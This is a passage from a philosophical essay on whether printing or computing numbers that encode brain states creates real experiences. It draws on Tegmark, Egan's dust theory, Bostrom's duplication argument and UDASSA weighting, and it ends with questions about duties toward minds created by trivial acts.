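2. The form of a computation is enough, by itself, for an experience.
3. So every experience that a state number could record exists anyway, outside time.
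4. So writing the number down adds no experience, and destroying the page removes none.

Worrying about printing makes sense only if you hold a position between this one and the physical-realisation view. On that intermediate position, the form is enough for an experience, but only once something physical carries it.

### From a number to somebody in pain

The first step of the argument is platonism about mathematics. People who reject platonism don't think there are any unwritten numbers for experiences to belong to, so they reject the argument at this step. They still have to decide whether printed digits are enough to produce an experience.

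In *Framing Consciousness*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, the user cousin_it argued that if a computer can be conscious, every imaginable experience already exists. cousin_it reasoned that the state of any program is a whole number, and that the same digits appear in the position of some particle in another galaxy when that position is written in base three. A commenter pointed out that consciousness could require physical causes, in which case a computer could be conscious even though the number describing its state was not. cousin_it agreed and added a note calling the post completely wrong.

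A participant in another online discussion, *Consciousness is information?* (2009), defended the second step. The participant argued that many different programs could simulate the same brain, and that the most obvious thing they share is information about the brain's state at each moment, so consciousness must be that information, not the process that produces it. Another participant replied that this doesn't explain why experience comes in a sequence. The programs also all work out the brain's later states from its earlier ones, so the argument doesn't favour information over process.

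Even if only the form matters, the second step can mean either that anything with the right form has the experience or that the form itself has it. The three-cell machine goes round a loop of three states, and so does a traffic light that turns green, yellow, red and green again. Platonists think the loop would exist without either of them, but the loop alone couldn't control traffic. The usual reasons for thinking that a computer could be in pain are about things that have a form, such as brains and chips, so they don't show that a form feels pain when nothing has it.

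The physicist Max Tegmark denies that there is a difference. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) he proposes that the physical world is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract objects with relations between them, and that every such structure is as real as ours to anyone inside it. He starts from the belief that there is a reality independent of humans. A complete description of it couldn't depend on human concepts, and he thinks this leaves only the relations. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts platonism and that reality must have a description free of anything subjective. But it argues that the world then only *instantiates* a structure, as the traffic light instantiates the loop, and doesn't have to be one.

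Tegmark also finds it hard to believe that some structures exist physically while others exist only mathematically, with nothing to explain the difference. *And the math will set you free* (2015) adds that his theory is economical, because it allows every structure and so needs no information to pick one out. These are reasons to take the theory seriously, but an unexplained difference can still be real, and an economical theory also has to fit what we observe.

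Tegmark has a good answer to the objection that pain takes time and numbers are timeless. In *Shut up and calculate* (2007) he compares a mathematical structure to a whole film on DVD. Nothing on the disc changes while it sits on a shelf, but the story still has a before and an after. The comparison doesn't support the idea that a single state number contains pain, because one state corresponds to only one frame of the film.

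Tegmark applies the same idea to simulations. A computer simulating our universe could store the universe's whole history at once instead of working it out. That history might fit on a memory stick if it were compressed into physical laws and a simple starting state. Tegmark thinks it would be absurd if the stick's existence affected whether the universe was real, and the same reasoning applies to a printed brain state. A commenter on *time panpsychism and substrate independence* accepts that an unrun simulation exists in Tegmark's sense but thinks that running it still matters, because more worlds then contain the experience. That depends on whether each copy of an experience counts separately.

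*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) reads Tegmark as saying that a description on a CD-ROM is enough to make a universe exist. It objects that under a suitable code the single digit 0 would describe every possible universe. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the disc makes the universe exist. But in *The Mathematical Universe*, the universe exists whether or not a memory stick describes it, so its existence doesn't depend on anyone reading the stick correctly.

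### Scattering a mind through the dust

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham reaches a similar conclusion by running a simulation out of order. He makes a Copy of himself, a simulated person who shares his memories. The computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then works backwards through the states in between, but the Copy experiences an ordinary ten seconds. Durham concludes that the experience depended only on the pattern, not on cause and effect inside the computer. If so, events scattered like dust across space and time could make up the same experience without a computer, as long as some way of connecting them gave the right pattern.

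Egan says in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, that Durham's experiment almost certainly couldn't be carried out as described, because the computer couldn't find the state at ten seconds without first computing thousands of earlier states. He wrote the scene because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea that the arrangement of the states in time or space shouldn't affect the experience. In a version he suggests could work, the computer would do the intermediate steps in some unusual code and only afterwards write the states in the ordinary code, in whatever order the experimenter liked.

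But if the code makes no difference, the hidden calculation already runs the Copy's mind in the normal order, with each state causing the next. The scrambled states that follow are only a display. Egan also accepts that the experiment would prove nothing, because the first state determines what the Copy will remember at the end, however the computer calculates it.

*Permutation City* leaves open who or what connects the dust. *Dust*, a web page by a reader who doesn't believe the dust theory, objects that finding the right connections would take as much computation as the theory was meant to avoid. The page reprints a 1999 parody in which Egan's final novel is a sheet of white cardboard with one spot of ink, from which readers can get every possible story.

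Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, but he hasn't heard a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. When people object that the states must cause one another, he answers that causality is nothing more than the correlations between states. That answer supports the theory less than it seems to, because a correlation is a pattern that holds across many cases, as when doors regularly open after people turn the handle. If someone picks out scattered specks of dust because they happen to fit successive moments of a life, that match need not hold anywhere else. So most such matches aren't causal, even if causality is only correlation.

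The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel set the reasoning out in eight steps in 2009, so that readers could see where to stop it:

1. It doesn't matter what a mind is made of, as long as its states are related in the right way to one another and to its inputs and outputs.
2. The states can be far apart. Someone who existed for only one second in every ten would still be conscious. So would someone with part of their mind in Paris and part in Rio, if the parts stayed in constant communication.
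3. The order of the states by an outside clock doesn't matter.
4. Contact with the outside world doesn't matter, since a brain in a vat could have the same experiences.
5. So if equivalents of all your mental states occur anywhere, in any order, you have a mental duplicate.
6. In a universe as vast as ours, they all do occur.
7. So you have a duplicate spread across space and time.
8. So there are very many such people, including other possible versions of you.

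If the conclusion is absurd, Schwitzgebel is inclined to reject the first, fifth or sixth step. He would reject the first by agreeing with Searle that the material matters. He might reject the fifth because mental states have to cause one another, but he has doubts about that requirement. Suppose lightning destroys you halfway through a thought and, by chance, an exact duplicate appears elsewhere at the same moment. Schwitzgebel suspects that the thought would carry on, even though nothing connects the two bodies.

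Several of his readers thought he had taken the fifth step too easily. One objection was that the parts in Paris and Rio communicate with each other, while specks of dust don't. Another reader compared a momentary state to a moment of dancing. The same posture could belong to the Charleston or the Funky Chicken, so if a body appeared in that posture for an instant in deep space, it would make little sense to ask which dance it was doing.

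The sixth step depends on how big the universe is. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the part we can observe had somehow produced a new brain-sized row of digits a trillion trillion times a second since the Big Bang, there would have been about 10¹²² rows. Under a fixed code, that is far too few to make a match with a particular brain state likely. So the step works only if the universe is far larger than the part we can see or the code is chosen after the fact. Schwitzgebel's version therefore doesn't guarantee, as platonism does, that writing the number down changes nothing. In a universe that was too small, a printed brain state might be the only one of its kind. But his version also requires states that are disposed to react in the right ways, and a state printed in ink has no such disposition.

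### Why isn't everything chaotic?

Egan himself doubts the theory because the world is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, he says, there would be billions of times more observers surrounded by chaos than observers in a world with uniform laws. Suppose a certain set of binary digits describes a woman and her memories, and forty more describe the room around her. Those forty digits have about a trillion possible settings. If a thousand of them describe a normal room, she is about a billion times more likely to find herself in a chaotic room than in a normal one.

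Somebody on the forum suggested that only people in orderly worlds would find the dust theory hard to believe, so our doubts aren't surprising. Others called this circular, because you could explain any observation by saying that only people who had made it would be discussing it. A better defence is that the same problem arises in ordinary physics. If the universe eventually settles into a long equilibrium, random motion will occasionally produce brains with false memories, and we would have to explain why we aren't among them.

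Another response is to give simple worlds more weight. In an essay defending a theory much like Egan's, the roboticist Hans Moravec says we are more likely to come across the number 5 than 53783425456, because fewer digits have to be right. For the same reason, he says, we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universe that can contain us. Tegmark considers a precise version, in which a description n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A world with a ten-bit description would weigh about a thousandth, and one with a twenty-bit description about a millionth. He admits that the weights depend on how we write the descriptions, and that there is no obvious choice.

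Egan's argument therefore counts against the theory only if all arrangements have equal weight. Someone who weights them unequally can keep the rest of the theory, including the conclusion that writing a number creates nobody.

### Does any choice matter?

The characters in *Permutation City* act as though their choices matter. They start a simulated world on real computers and expect it to continue in the dust after the computers stop. In the 1998 review *Simulated Leibniz*, Shalizi says this makes no sense, because on their own theory that world exists whatever they do. A reader asked Egan why characters who believed this would still care about reaching their goals. He answered that some people would become passive and some wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. His answer is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't settle whether the passive people are making a mistake.

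Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, argues that a simulation stays the same inside however we transform its data, as long as we adjust the program that displays it. We could transform the data until only a ticking clock was left, with a book describing what each tick stood for. Then we could throw away the clock and read the book at any pace. To explain how the simulated world could survive these changes, he says that it existed all along and that computers, books and even brains are ways of looking at it. He accepts what he calls the "scary moral implications" of this view. People who simulate individuals writhing in pain are not necessarily more wicked than novelists, because "the suffering preexists in the underlying Platonic worlds; authors merely look on."

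Moravec still thinks that cruelty to the people around us matters more than cruelty in a video game, because we can't undo what we do in our own world and must live in the world we choose. He thinks a simulation matters only if it warps the people watching or if its tortured minds escape and take revenge. But this gives a cruel person only a self-interested reason to hold back, which doesn't protect his victim if he can prevent any consequences for himself. Moravec admits that a secure physical enclosure holding someone in pain might be no different from a game.

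Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. David Lewis defended *modal realism*, the view that every way a world could be is a way that some world is, and that the other worlds are as real as ours, though nothing in one can affect another. On this view, if you leave a child to drown, your "counterpart", somebody very like you in another world, saves a child very like her. In 1974 Robert Adams asked what could then be wrong with bringing about evils, since "they will occur in some other possible world anyway" (quoted in Cresswell 2005, *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*).

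Mark Heller developed the objection in more detail in 2003. Roz can save a girl called Righty from drowning on Earth, while Lisa can save a girl called Lefty on another planet. Linked particles in their brains guarantee that exactly one of them will choose to attempt a rescue. Since one girl will live and one will die whatever Roz does, Heller thinks she may have no clear duty to save Righty. He argues that modal realism puts everybody in Roz's position all the time. But people obviously should save drowning children, so he concludes that modal realism is false.

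Lewis replied that we don't want good things to happen just anywhere among the worlds. Someone who wants to survive isn't satisfied if only a counterpart in another world does. Similarly, he held that you are answerable for the harm you cause here but not for evils in other worlds. He thought the problem arose only for an especially pure utilitarian, who cares about the total amount of good and not at all about where it is. In *Reply to McMichael*, he calls it a strange doctrine that only the total balance of good and evil matters.

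This reply is less comfortable for people who worry about printed numbers, because many of them care about suffering wherever it occurs. Cresswell also finds it odd as an account of morality. In discussions of poverty abroad, some people say that we are responsible only for our own, and others reject that. Cresswell prefers to say that "your counterpart saves her" means only that you could have saved her. If you couldn't have, nobody could blame you for letting her drown.

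Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, defends Lewis with a puzzle about prediction. You can take a closed box alone or take both it and a box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Lewis would take both, since his choice can't change what is in the closed box and he gets an extra thousand either way. Hill says the same reasoning applies to the drowning child.

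| | Your counterpart saves a child | Your counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| You save the child | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| You let her drown | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

You can't affect which column you are in, and in either column one more child lives if you save her. People who would take only the closed box will object that your counterpart always does the opposite of what you do, so the outcomes with two saved or two dead never happen.

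The same table gives no reason to leave a number unprinted. If the pain in the number exists whether or not anyone prints it, both rows are the same. Saving a child changes what happens to her, but printing the number only puts a description of the pain on paper and doesn't cause it. Platonists about minds can therefore agree with Lewis that they shouldn't hit people, and still accept printing any number.

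Running a simulation is a harder case for platonists. If a computer can have the form of a mind in pain, then whoever switches it on causes a pain in our world, whatever else exists. A platonist who accepts Lewis's reply therefore has a reason not to switch it on. To agree with Moravec that there is no such reason, they would have to say that the computer only shows us a pain that is somewhere else. But Moravec says the same about brains, so it is hard to see how hitting someone could be any worse than running the simulation.

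Adams and Heller conclude from modal realism's moral implications that it is false, and someone could argue against platonic minds in the same way. The philosopher Alex Barber points out that nobody counts a scientific theory's moral implications as evidence against it, and that philosophers have not properly worked out whether philosophical theories are different. It seems safer to reject platonic minds because the inference from a form to a subject is weak.

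### Naming a number without writing it

A commenter on *Framing Consciousness* suggested a middle position, in which a number can't amount to a consciousness unless something in the universe uniquely specifies it. Printing the number would then matter. Writing out the complete state of a conscious machine would be enough, but writing "a conscious Turing machine" or "the set of all integers" would not, because neither phrase picks out one state.

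cousin_it asked what counts as specifying a number. Does a particle's position count, if somebody could measure it in inches and write it in base three? Does a computer that prints the digits of π bring every possible person to life if it runs for long enough? What about digits that describe a world only when we invert them, or square them, or add one? The commenter could answer most of this by choosing one code in advance. That leaves the computer printing π, which would cause an experience if it ever reached the right digits, though nobody should expect to wait that long.

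The word "specifies" causes more trouble. The phrase "the smallest number that records a person in agony under the standard code" specifies exactly one number, provided that the code and "agony" have precise meanings. On this proposal, writing the phrase would be enough to cause the agony, even though nobody knows which number it is. "The state of Ann's brain at noon yesterday" also specifies one number, so if Ann had a toothache then, writing that phrase in a diary would cause a second toothache.

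The commenter could require that the digits follow from the inscription by calculation alone. This excludes Ann's number, because you would have to examine her to find it. It excludes the smallest number only if no program could test for agony. If a program could, a computer could in principle find the number by counting upwards and testing each one.

The proposal also covers short programs. "Start at 5 and rotate left three million and one times" specifies the number 3 as definitely as writing 3 does. If a simulated world grew from simple rules and a simple starting state, a program of a few pages might specify the brain state of one of its inhabitants, which would take about 10¹¹ pages to print. Under the proposal, those few pages would count as much as the printout. This would be hard to deny, because we normally treat a compressed file as a copy of the original, and it too is a set of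 instructions for producing digits.

But somebody has to run the program to get the digits, and running it would normally mean working through the person's life up to that moment. If the pain is already there when someone writes the program, running it seems to add nothing, which computationalists will find hard to accept. If the pain comes only when the program runs, then specifying the number doesn't cause it. The commenter could insist that the digits be written out in full, but would then have to explain why a compressed file doesn't count.

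The short story *A Simulacrum of Revenge* takes the proposal further. A djinn that wants to make a human suffer wonders whether it can do so without computing anything, by choosing a starting state and the rule for how it changes, or even by just imagining them. Then it accidentally imagines a slightly different state, one that leads to the human being extremely happy. It worries that it has created a huge amount of happiness, and decides that this is too much power even for a djinn.

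Very few long numbers can be named by a short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long numbers. Moravec illustrates this with a library of all possible books, arranged alphabetically. That short phrase describes the whole library, but to find one book you have to choose its first letter, then its second, and so on to the end, which is as much work as writing it. Tegmark makes a similar point about a simple theory that describes every possible universe. To say which one we are in, we would have to add a kind of telephone number, which could be extremely long. A real person's brain state includes whatever she happened to see and remember, so a program that named it would probably need a long number too, unless her whole world followed from simple rules and she was easy to find in it.

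## Would a thousand printed copies mean a thousand sufferers?

Suppose a printed record of a brain in pain contains the pain. If somebody prints 1,000 copies, there could be 1,000 pains or still only one. People disagree about this even for ordinary brains. For a single instant of the brain, the 1,000 copies would make a pile ten million kilometres high, about 26 times the distance to the Moon.

### Counting books or counting novels

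In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains that are identical down to the last atom have two experiences or one. *Duplication* is the view that they have two experiences, which feel exactly alike. *Unification* is the view that they have one experience between them. Two copies of *Emma* can likewise be counted as two books or as one novel. The number of experiences is a separate question from the number of people, since someone could hold that one person has two identical experiences at once, or that two people share one.

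Bostrom defends duplication mainly by pointing out what unification would imply. If unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, and torturing someone does no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that a distant brain has already been in.

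The universe may also be infinite. Chance processes have some probability of producing any given brain state, so in an infinite universe every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Under unification, nobody could then cause a pain, and Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with that consequence. Bruno (2008), in an online discussion of the paper, called this reasoning "wishful thinking". Bruno thinks ethics survives because some histories are rarer than others, even if all of them occur. But whatever makes a history common would then have to matter morally in the way that extra copies do for Bostrom.

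Duplication doesn't completely solve the problem an infinite universe poses for ethics either. If infinitely many brains already have a certain pain, adding one more leaves the number infinite. To say that torture makes things worse, we would still need something like Lewis's reply about other worlds.

Bostrom's other argument against unification is about scientific evidence, not ethics. Scientists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, some people will read 3.1 because of an error, even if the true value is 2.7. We can trust our reading because far more people would get 2.7 than 3.1 if 2.7 were right. But if each possible experience exists only once, however often brains repeat it, the wrong reading is as common as the right one and our evidence is worthless. This is a stronger reason to reject unification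 than the ethical argument, although a unificationist could look for another way to make the right reading more likely.

Bostrom could find only one explicit opinion in print, Zuboff's, which favoured unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of the brains, no single step would move you, yet you would finish at the other end. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are. There are two lumps of brain matter throughout, and each can have its own experience whichever one is you.

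The two views give very different answers about printing, if we continue to assume that an inscription is enough for an experience.

| What somebody does | Experiences added under duplication | Experiences added under unification |
|---|---|---|
| Prints 1,000 copies of a pain that someone has already had | 1,000 | 0 |
| Prints 1,000 copies of an invented pain that nobody has had | 1,000 | 1 |
| Backs up an existing file twice | 2 | 0 |

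The first row has zeros under unification because it makes no difference how long ago the matching brain existed. Under unification, printing a recording of real torture therefore adds no pain, but making up a new recording might.

Under duplication, we have to decide what counts as a copy. Some backup programs detect identical files and store the data only once, so the user may see three files where the disk holds one. Other systems make extra copies to guard against damage. If inscriptions cause experiences, we should count the copies physically on the disk rather than the file names in the folder.

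A page recording ten minutes of pain could also last a century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the length of a pleasant or unpleasant experience is the time it takes by a clock or the time it seems to take. If clock time matters, a copy on good paper would contain more pain than one on newsprint, because it would last longer. If only felt time matters, each copy contains ten minutes of pain, however long it lasts.

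### How one mind could become two

Bostrom next assumes that a computer can have experiences and asks when one computer becomes two. He starts with a copper wire and imagines a plane running along its length. This changes nothing, because the plane is imaginary. An engineer then puts a thin insulating sheet where the plane was, and finally cuts through the sheet and moves the halves apart. If the engineer does this to every part of the computer, the result is two computers.

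Bostrom argues that the second mind appears when the insulation is added. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half responds only to what happens in that half. He notes that Klein's account of computation in terms of dispositions implies the same.

We can't apply this test to ink. A printed digit has depth, so with a sharp enough blade we could split a sheet edgewise into two thinner sheets, both legible. But no current flows in the ink, and neither half depended on the other before the cut. Someone who thinks the form of the digits is enough for an experience could say that the thick sheet already contained two copies, or a thousand, one for each layer of ink. They could also say that it was one copy until somebody split it. The idea that form is enough doesn't settle which count is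 right, so the number of sufferers is unclear even for a single printed copy.

A computer can also be partway between one computer and two, since the engineer could insulate the parts one at a time. Doubling a single logic gate wouldn't create a second mind, because one gate does too little to have an experience. Once the doubled stretch of circuit is large enough to have had some experience by itself, that part of the experience exists twice. Similarly, photocopying half the pages of a brain record would add whatever experience, if any, those pages could contain alone.

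### Three tenths of a pain

A stranger case is a computer made of unreliable parts. An AND gate should give 1 when both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Bostrom imagines gates that do this only 99% of the time, and a run in which every gate happens to work correctly every time. Such a run is possible, though with a million gate operations its probability is only about one in 10⁴³⁶⁵.

If each gate contains a reliable mechanism that a chance device sometimes disconnects, we can check whether the computer ran the program or only mimicked it. It ran the program if nothing was disconnected, and only mimicked it if some gates were disconnected and gave the right answers by luck. But a gate might have no reliable mechanism, only a disposition to be right 99% of the time. We could lower that figure step by step until the gates produced random digits. A perfectly reliable computer has the experience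 and a random one doesn't, but Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny change in reliability somewhere in between would switch the whole experience off.

Bostrom concludes that the quantity of an experience can be a fraction. A computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, or a pain might shrink from 1 unit to 0.3 units while feeling the same. He says there is less pain in the same sense as when one person has a certain pain instead of two people. This comparison is hard to apply to fractions. We can point to a second sufferer, but nobody is better off when there is 0.3 of a sufferer instead of 1. It might be clearer to say that there is no fact about whether the unreliable computer runs the program. Bostrom allows this, and suggests that we could then use fractions to make our idea of a mind more precise.

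Bostrom's fractional quantities of experience weaken the argument about the surgeon and the chips, which relied on how strange it would be for a pain to fade without the patient noticing. Searle imagined that a patient might find herself going blind while her voice calmly reported a red object. In Bostrom's version, the quantity of her experience falls while its quality stays the same, so she has nothing to notice. He doesn't claim that chips would have this effect, only that the argument doesn't rule it out.

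The Global Priorities Institute also asks whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. Even if they can, Bostrom's reasoning about fractions of an experience doesn't imply that a faded printout contains 0.3 of a pain. His fractions measure how reliably parts respond to one another, and the digits on even a crisp printout don't respond to one another.

### A computer made of water

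The *slicing problem* is a thought experiment that makes it easier to picture one computer becoming two. The computer is made of water pipes, where a stream stands for 1 and no stream for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output, while a single stream shoots past the cup into a drain. Swapping the cup and the drain gives an exclusive-or gate. With enough of both gates, the machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, up to the limits of its memory.

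Every pipe and gate has a narrow slit along its length. When someone presses a button, thin sheets slide into the slits and divide each stream into a front half and a back half. Food colouring poured into the front half now stays there. Both halves continue the same computation, each using half the water. Pressing the button again removes the sheets.

Under duplication, pressing the button creates a second mind. With more sheets, each half could be sliced again, and ten rounds would give 1,024 minds with no extra water. If the original mind was in pain, there would be 1,024 pains. Some people find this unbelievable because they expect the amount of experience to depend on the amount of matter or energy involved.

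Unification avoids this only while the halves match. If someone disturbs the water in the front half and the two computations drift apart, there must at some point be two minds. If the slightest difference is enough, then poking the water, rather than pressing a button, creates the second mind. If the difference has to reach a threshold, the small change that reaches it creates the second mind. The second mind could also arrive gradually, but then it is unclear what a fraction of a mind is and which half it belongs to. Unification also implies an odd way to relieve suffering. If three simulated people had slightly different pains, someone could reduce the three pains to one by adjusting the simulations until they matched, even if that made one person's pain worse.

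A defender of duplication can say that the button turns one computer into two. Before the slice, blocking the front of a pipe would have sent the water round the back. After it, somebody could use the two halves to work on different problems. The number of calculators in the world doesn't depend only on how much plastic there is, and if minds are computations, it isn't obvious why the number of minds should depend only on how much material there is.

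Other people respond by giving up the idea that computation is enough for experience. On some theories, experience belongs to a physical field, such as the electromagnetic field in a brain, and depends on its energy, so slicing the system would divide the experience instead of multiplying it. These theories give no reason to worry that printed numbers suffer. Percy (2024) argues that every computational theory the paper examines is under pressure to weaken one of three claims: that computation makes a causal difference, that the material doesn't matter, or that only some things are conscious. Percy thinks some complex algorithm might still escape the problem, but that none specified so far does.

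### Infinitely many minds in one machine

The water computer can be sliced only so many times before the streams are too thin. *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountable infinity of value on finite hardware*, a post on LessWrong, describes a program that seems to have no such limit. The program is a *hypervisor*, which manages *virtual machines*, computers that another computer simulates. Every virtual machine has a real number as its address, such as 3.14 or the square root of 2. The user can tell the hypervisor to start all the machines from 0 to 10 and load a happy simulated person onto each.

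There are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than whole numbers, so the user has apparently created uncountably many happy people. The hardware can handle this because the hypervisor runs one ordinary virtual machine for the whole segment. If the user later gives the machines from 0 to 4 a different instruction, the hypervisor copies the one it is running and uses one copy for each part. The amount of computation depends on the number of segments, which is always finite.

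A unificationist would say that all these people are identical and count once. The poster responds by giving them different names. If you ask the person on machine 3.14 for a name, the screen shows "Charlie", and if you ask the one on 1.41, it shows "Peter". The hypervisor works out the name from the address and inserts it just before the answer appears.

The poster concludes that what a machine computes depends on how we interpret it, and that *utilitarianism*, which tells us to produce as much wellbeing as possible, can't be combined with moral concern for digital minds. Once somebody had run the program, the total wellbeing would be infinite, so nothing anyone did afterwards could raise it.

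One commenter objected that the hypervisor runs only as many different machines as there are segments. The poster agreed that this is true of the program's inner workings, but said that we could also describe the system by its interface, its semiconductors or its electrons. There are uncountably many minds at the interface and none among the electrons, so it seems arbitrary to count them at the level of the program's inner workings.

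The count isn't arbitrary if an experience requires states that cause one another. The hardware works out each state of the happy person once, so there is one process to count. The names don't change this, because they appear on the screen and not in anybody's mind. A person who thought of himself as Charlie would have different memories from one who thought of himself as Peter, so the hypervisor would have to simulate them separately. It could then simulate only as many people as the hardware had room for.

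A printer's display can similarly say "1,000 copies" before any paper has moved. We would count the sheets in the tray.

People who think the form of a computation is enough for an experience can't appeal to what the hardware does. They have to explain why a description of 1,000 printed sheets doesn't count as 1,000 sheets.

Another commenter suggested that minds might differ in weight, so that even infinitely many simulated minds could matter less than a few biological ones. They argued that we are typical minds and aren't simulated, so simulated minds must carry little weight. This assumes we know we aren't simulated. But a mind's weight doesn't have to depend on whether it is biological.

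### Weight by length of description

On one proposal, a mind has less weight the more information it takes to pick it out. The idea comes from the *universal distribution*, which gives each row of binary digits the probability that a computer able to run any program would print it if fed random digits as its program. A given program of n digits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs contribute most. The weight of a row is roughly 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one mind takes k more bits to pick out than another, it gets about 2⁻ᵏ times the other's weight.

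According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first applied this to observers on an internet mailing list. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) briefly stated the theory, which combines the universal distribution with the assumption that you should think of your present moment of experience as randomly selected from all such moments. *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that the shortest program for someone like you has two parts, one that produces a universe and another that finds you in it. The theory is about what you should expect to experience, so using the same weights to decide how much somebody's pain matters goes beyond it.

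We can use the four-digit mind from earlier, 1011, to compare two printed pages. One page has 1011 on it in the ordinary code. The other has 0110, which becomes 1011 only under the exclusive-or key 1101. Both need directions to the page and a statement of the ordinary code, so the only difference is that the second also needs the key.

| Inscription | Extra bits for the key | Weight compared with the plain inscription |
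|---|---|---|
| Four-digit mind, plain | 0 | 1 |
| Four-digit mind, keyed | 4 | 1/16 |
| Brain state of 10¹⁵ bits, plain | 0 | 1 |
| Brain state of 10¹⁵ bits, keyed | 10¹⁵ | About one in 10 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Even that tiny weight doesn't come from the page of random digits, because a program with the brain state built into it would be shorter than one containing an equally long key and directions to the page. But a program can copy the brain state from the plain inscription instead of containing it. About 340 bits would be enough to specify any place in the observable universe to within ten centimetres, and any time since the Big Bang to within a second.

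If somebody has written the key on a second disk, the program needs directions to both disks but no longer has to contain the key. This adds at most a few hundred bits to the program, instead of 10¹⁵. The keyed inscription then weighs perhaps 10¹⁰² times less than the plain one, but still far more than it would if the key weren't written down. So on this theory, writing down a key can matter far more than printing the number it unlocks.

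Weighting also prevents infinite totals. Most addresses take many digits to specify, and the weights of all the machines add up to at most 1, however many addresses the hypervisor provides.

UDASSA is less helpful with the print run. *Summary of UDASSA* says that more exact copies mean more weight. This holds if the shortest way to find each copy is to give its position in space, because every copy then needs about as many bits as a single copy would, and 1,000 copies have 1,000 times the weight. But suppose the copies are on a pallet, and the shortest way to find one is to find the pallet and then give the copy's number. The number adds about ten bits, so each copy has roughly a thousandth of the weight that a single copy on the pallet would have, and all 1,000 together have about the same weight as that single copy.

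The same problem affects the water computer. If a program finds a mind by pointing to some of the matter it is made of, it has more places to point to in a thick computer than in a thin one. Slicing the thick computer into thin ones leaves the total weight unchanged, which some people find attractive. But a mind would then get more weight from thick wires than from thin ones, though it couldn't feel the difference, and a pain printed in bold would count for more than the same pain in ordinary type. If the program finds whole computers or whole pages instead, thickness doesn't matter. To decide which applies, we would need to know the shortest program, and no general method can find it.

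### Does a pain matter less if it is hard to describe?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Supporters answer that the choice of language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can run in another if we add a translator. King and Ravid's *UDASSA*, a forum's reference entry, states this as a limit on how far the theory can differ from a rival. The limit depends only on how complicated the rival is.

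The limit can be very loose. If the translator between two languages is 1,000 bits long, the weights they give the same thing can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Somebody could also invent a language with the key for the random page built in, so that the random page would be plain and the ordinary inscription would need a key. The translator between that language and the original one would be about 10¹⁵ bits long, so the limit permits the reversal we wanted to exclude. We can reply that a language containing a brain-sized key is obviously rigged, but then we are relying on a sense of which languages are natural, which the theory was supposed to replace.

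The theory's developers had other doubts. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, reports a challenge from Dai about devices that could do what no computer can, such as telling whether any given program will ever stop. The universal distribution gives these devices a probability of zero, which is reasonable only if we are certain they can't exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, called the theory flawed but thought it might lead to something more general. These doubts don't affect printed numbers much, since a computer can print any finite number.

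Using the weights in ethics is harder to defend. Suppose a hospital has a million patients in identical pain, in identical rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. If the shortest way to pick out a patient is by room number, the first number takes one binary digit and the last takes twenty, so the patient in the last room would get about two millionths of the weight of the patient in the first. A doctor who followed the weights and had one dose of morphine would have to give it to the first patient, even if it would relieve her for only a second and would relieve the last patient for a day.

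Even if a hospital's room numbers wouldn't appear in the shortest program, something else would have to, and it is hard to think of any feature of a description that would make the morphine less urgent. The patients are equally real and their brains do not differ, even if supporters can say that the weight measures how much of the pain exists, not how bad it feels.

The weights make more sense as a measure of doubt. If someone claims that a page of random digits contains a person in agony, and needs a key as long as the page to show it, we have good reason to think the person isn't there. We have no such doubt about the patients in the hospital.

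## What would people owe to minds created by trivial acts?

If writing certain numbers creates someone who suffers, what people should do depends on whether they can tell which numbers those are. A technician who has a file recording ten minutes of agony knows what she would be printing, but a man adding up a restaurant bill has no idea whether one of his sums is such a number.

### Creating someone who only suffers

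Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years without any happiness. Nobody else would gain or lose anything. Pummer thinks it is clearly wrong to press the button. If printing the agony file creates a sufferer, the technician's print button does the same thing as Zeke's button, except that the life is shorter, so she shouldn't press it either.

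It is less clear what she should do with a file that records ten minutes of happiness. According to the *procreation asymmetry*, we are morally required not to create people who would be miserable, but we are not required to create people just because they would be happy. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* limits this claim to reasons that can require an act, as opposed to reasons that only commend or justify it. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore still think it would be kind to print the file.

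Raising a child takes years of work and a lot of money, which is enough to explain why parents have no duty to keep having happy children, even without the asymmetry. That explanation doesn't cover the technician, because copying a file takes almost no work or money. If there is any requiring reason to create happy minds, she should apparently fill every available disk with them. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan argues that the difference between harming and benefiting supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which there is still some requiring reason to create lives worth living.

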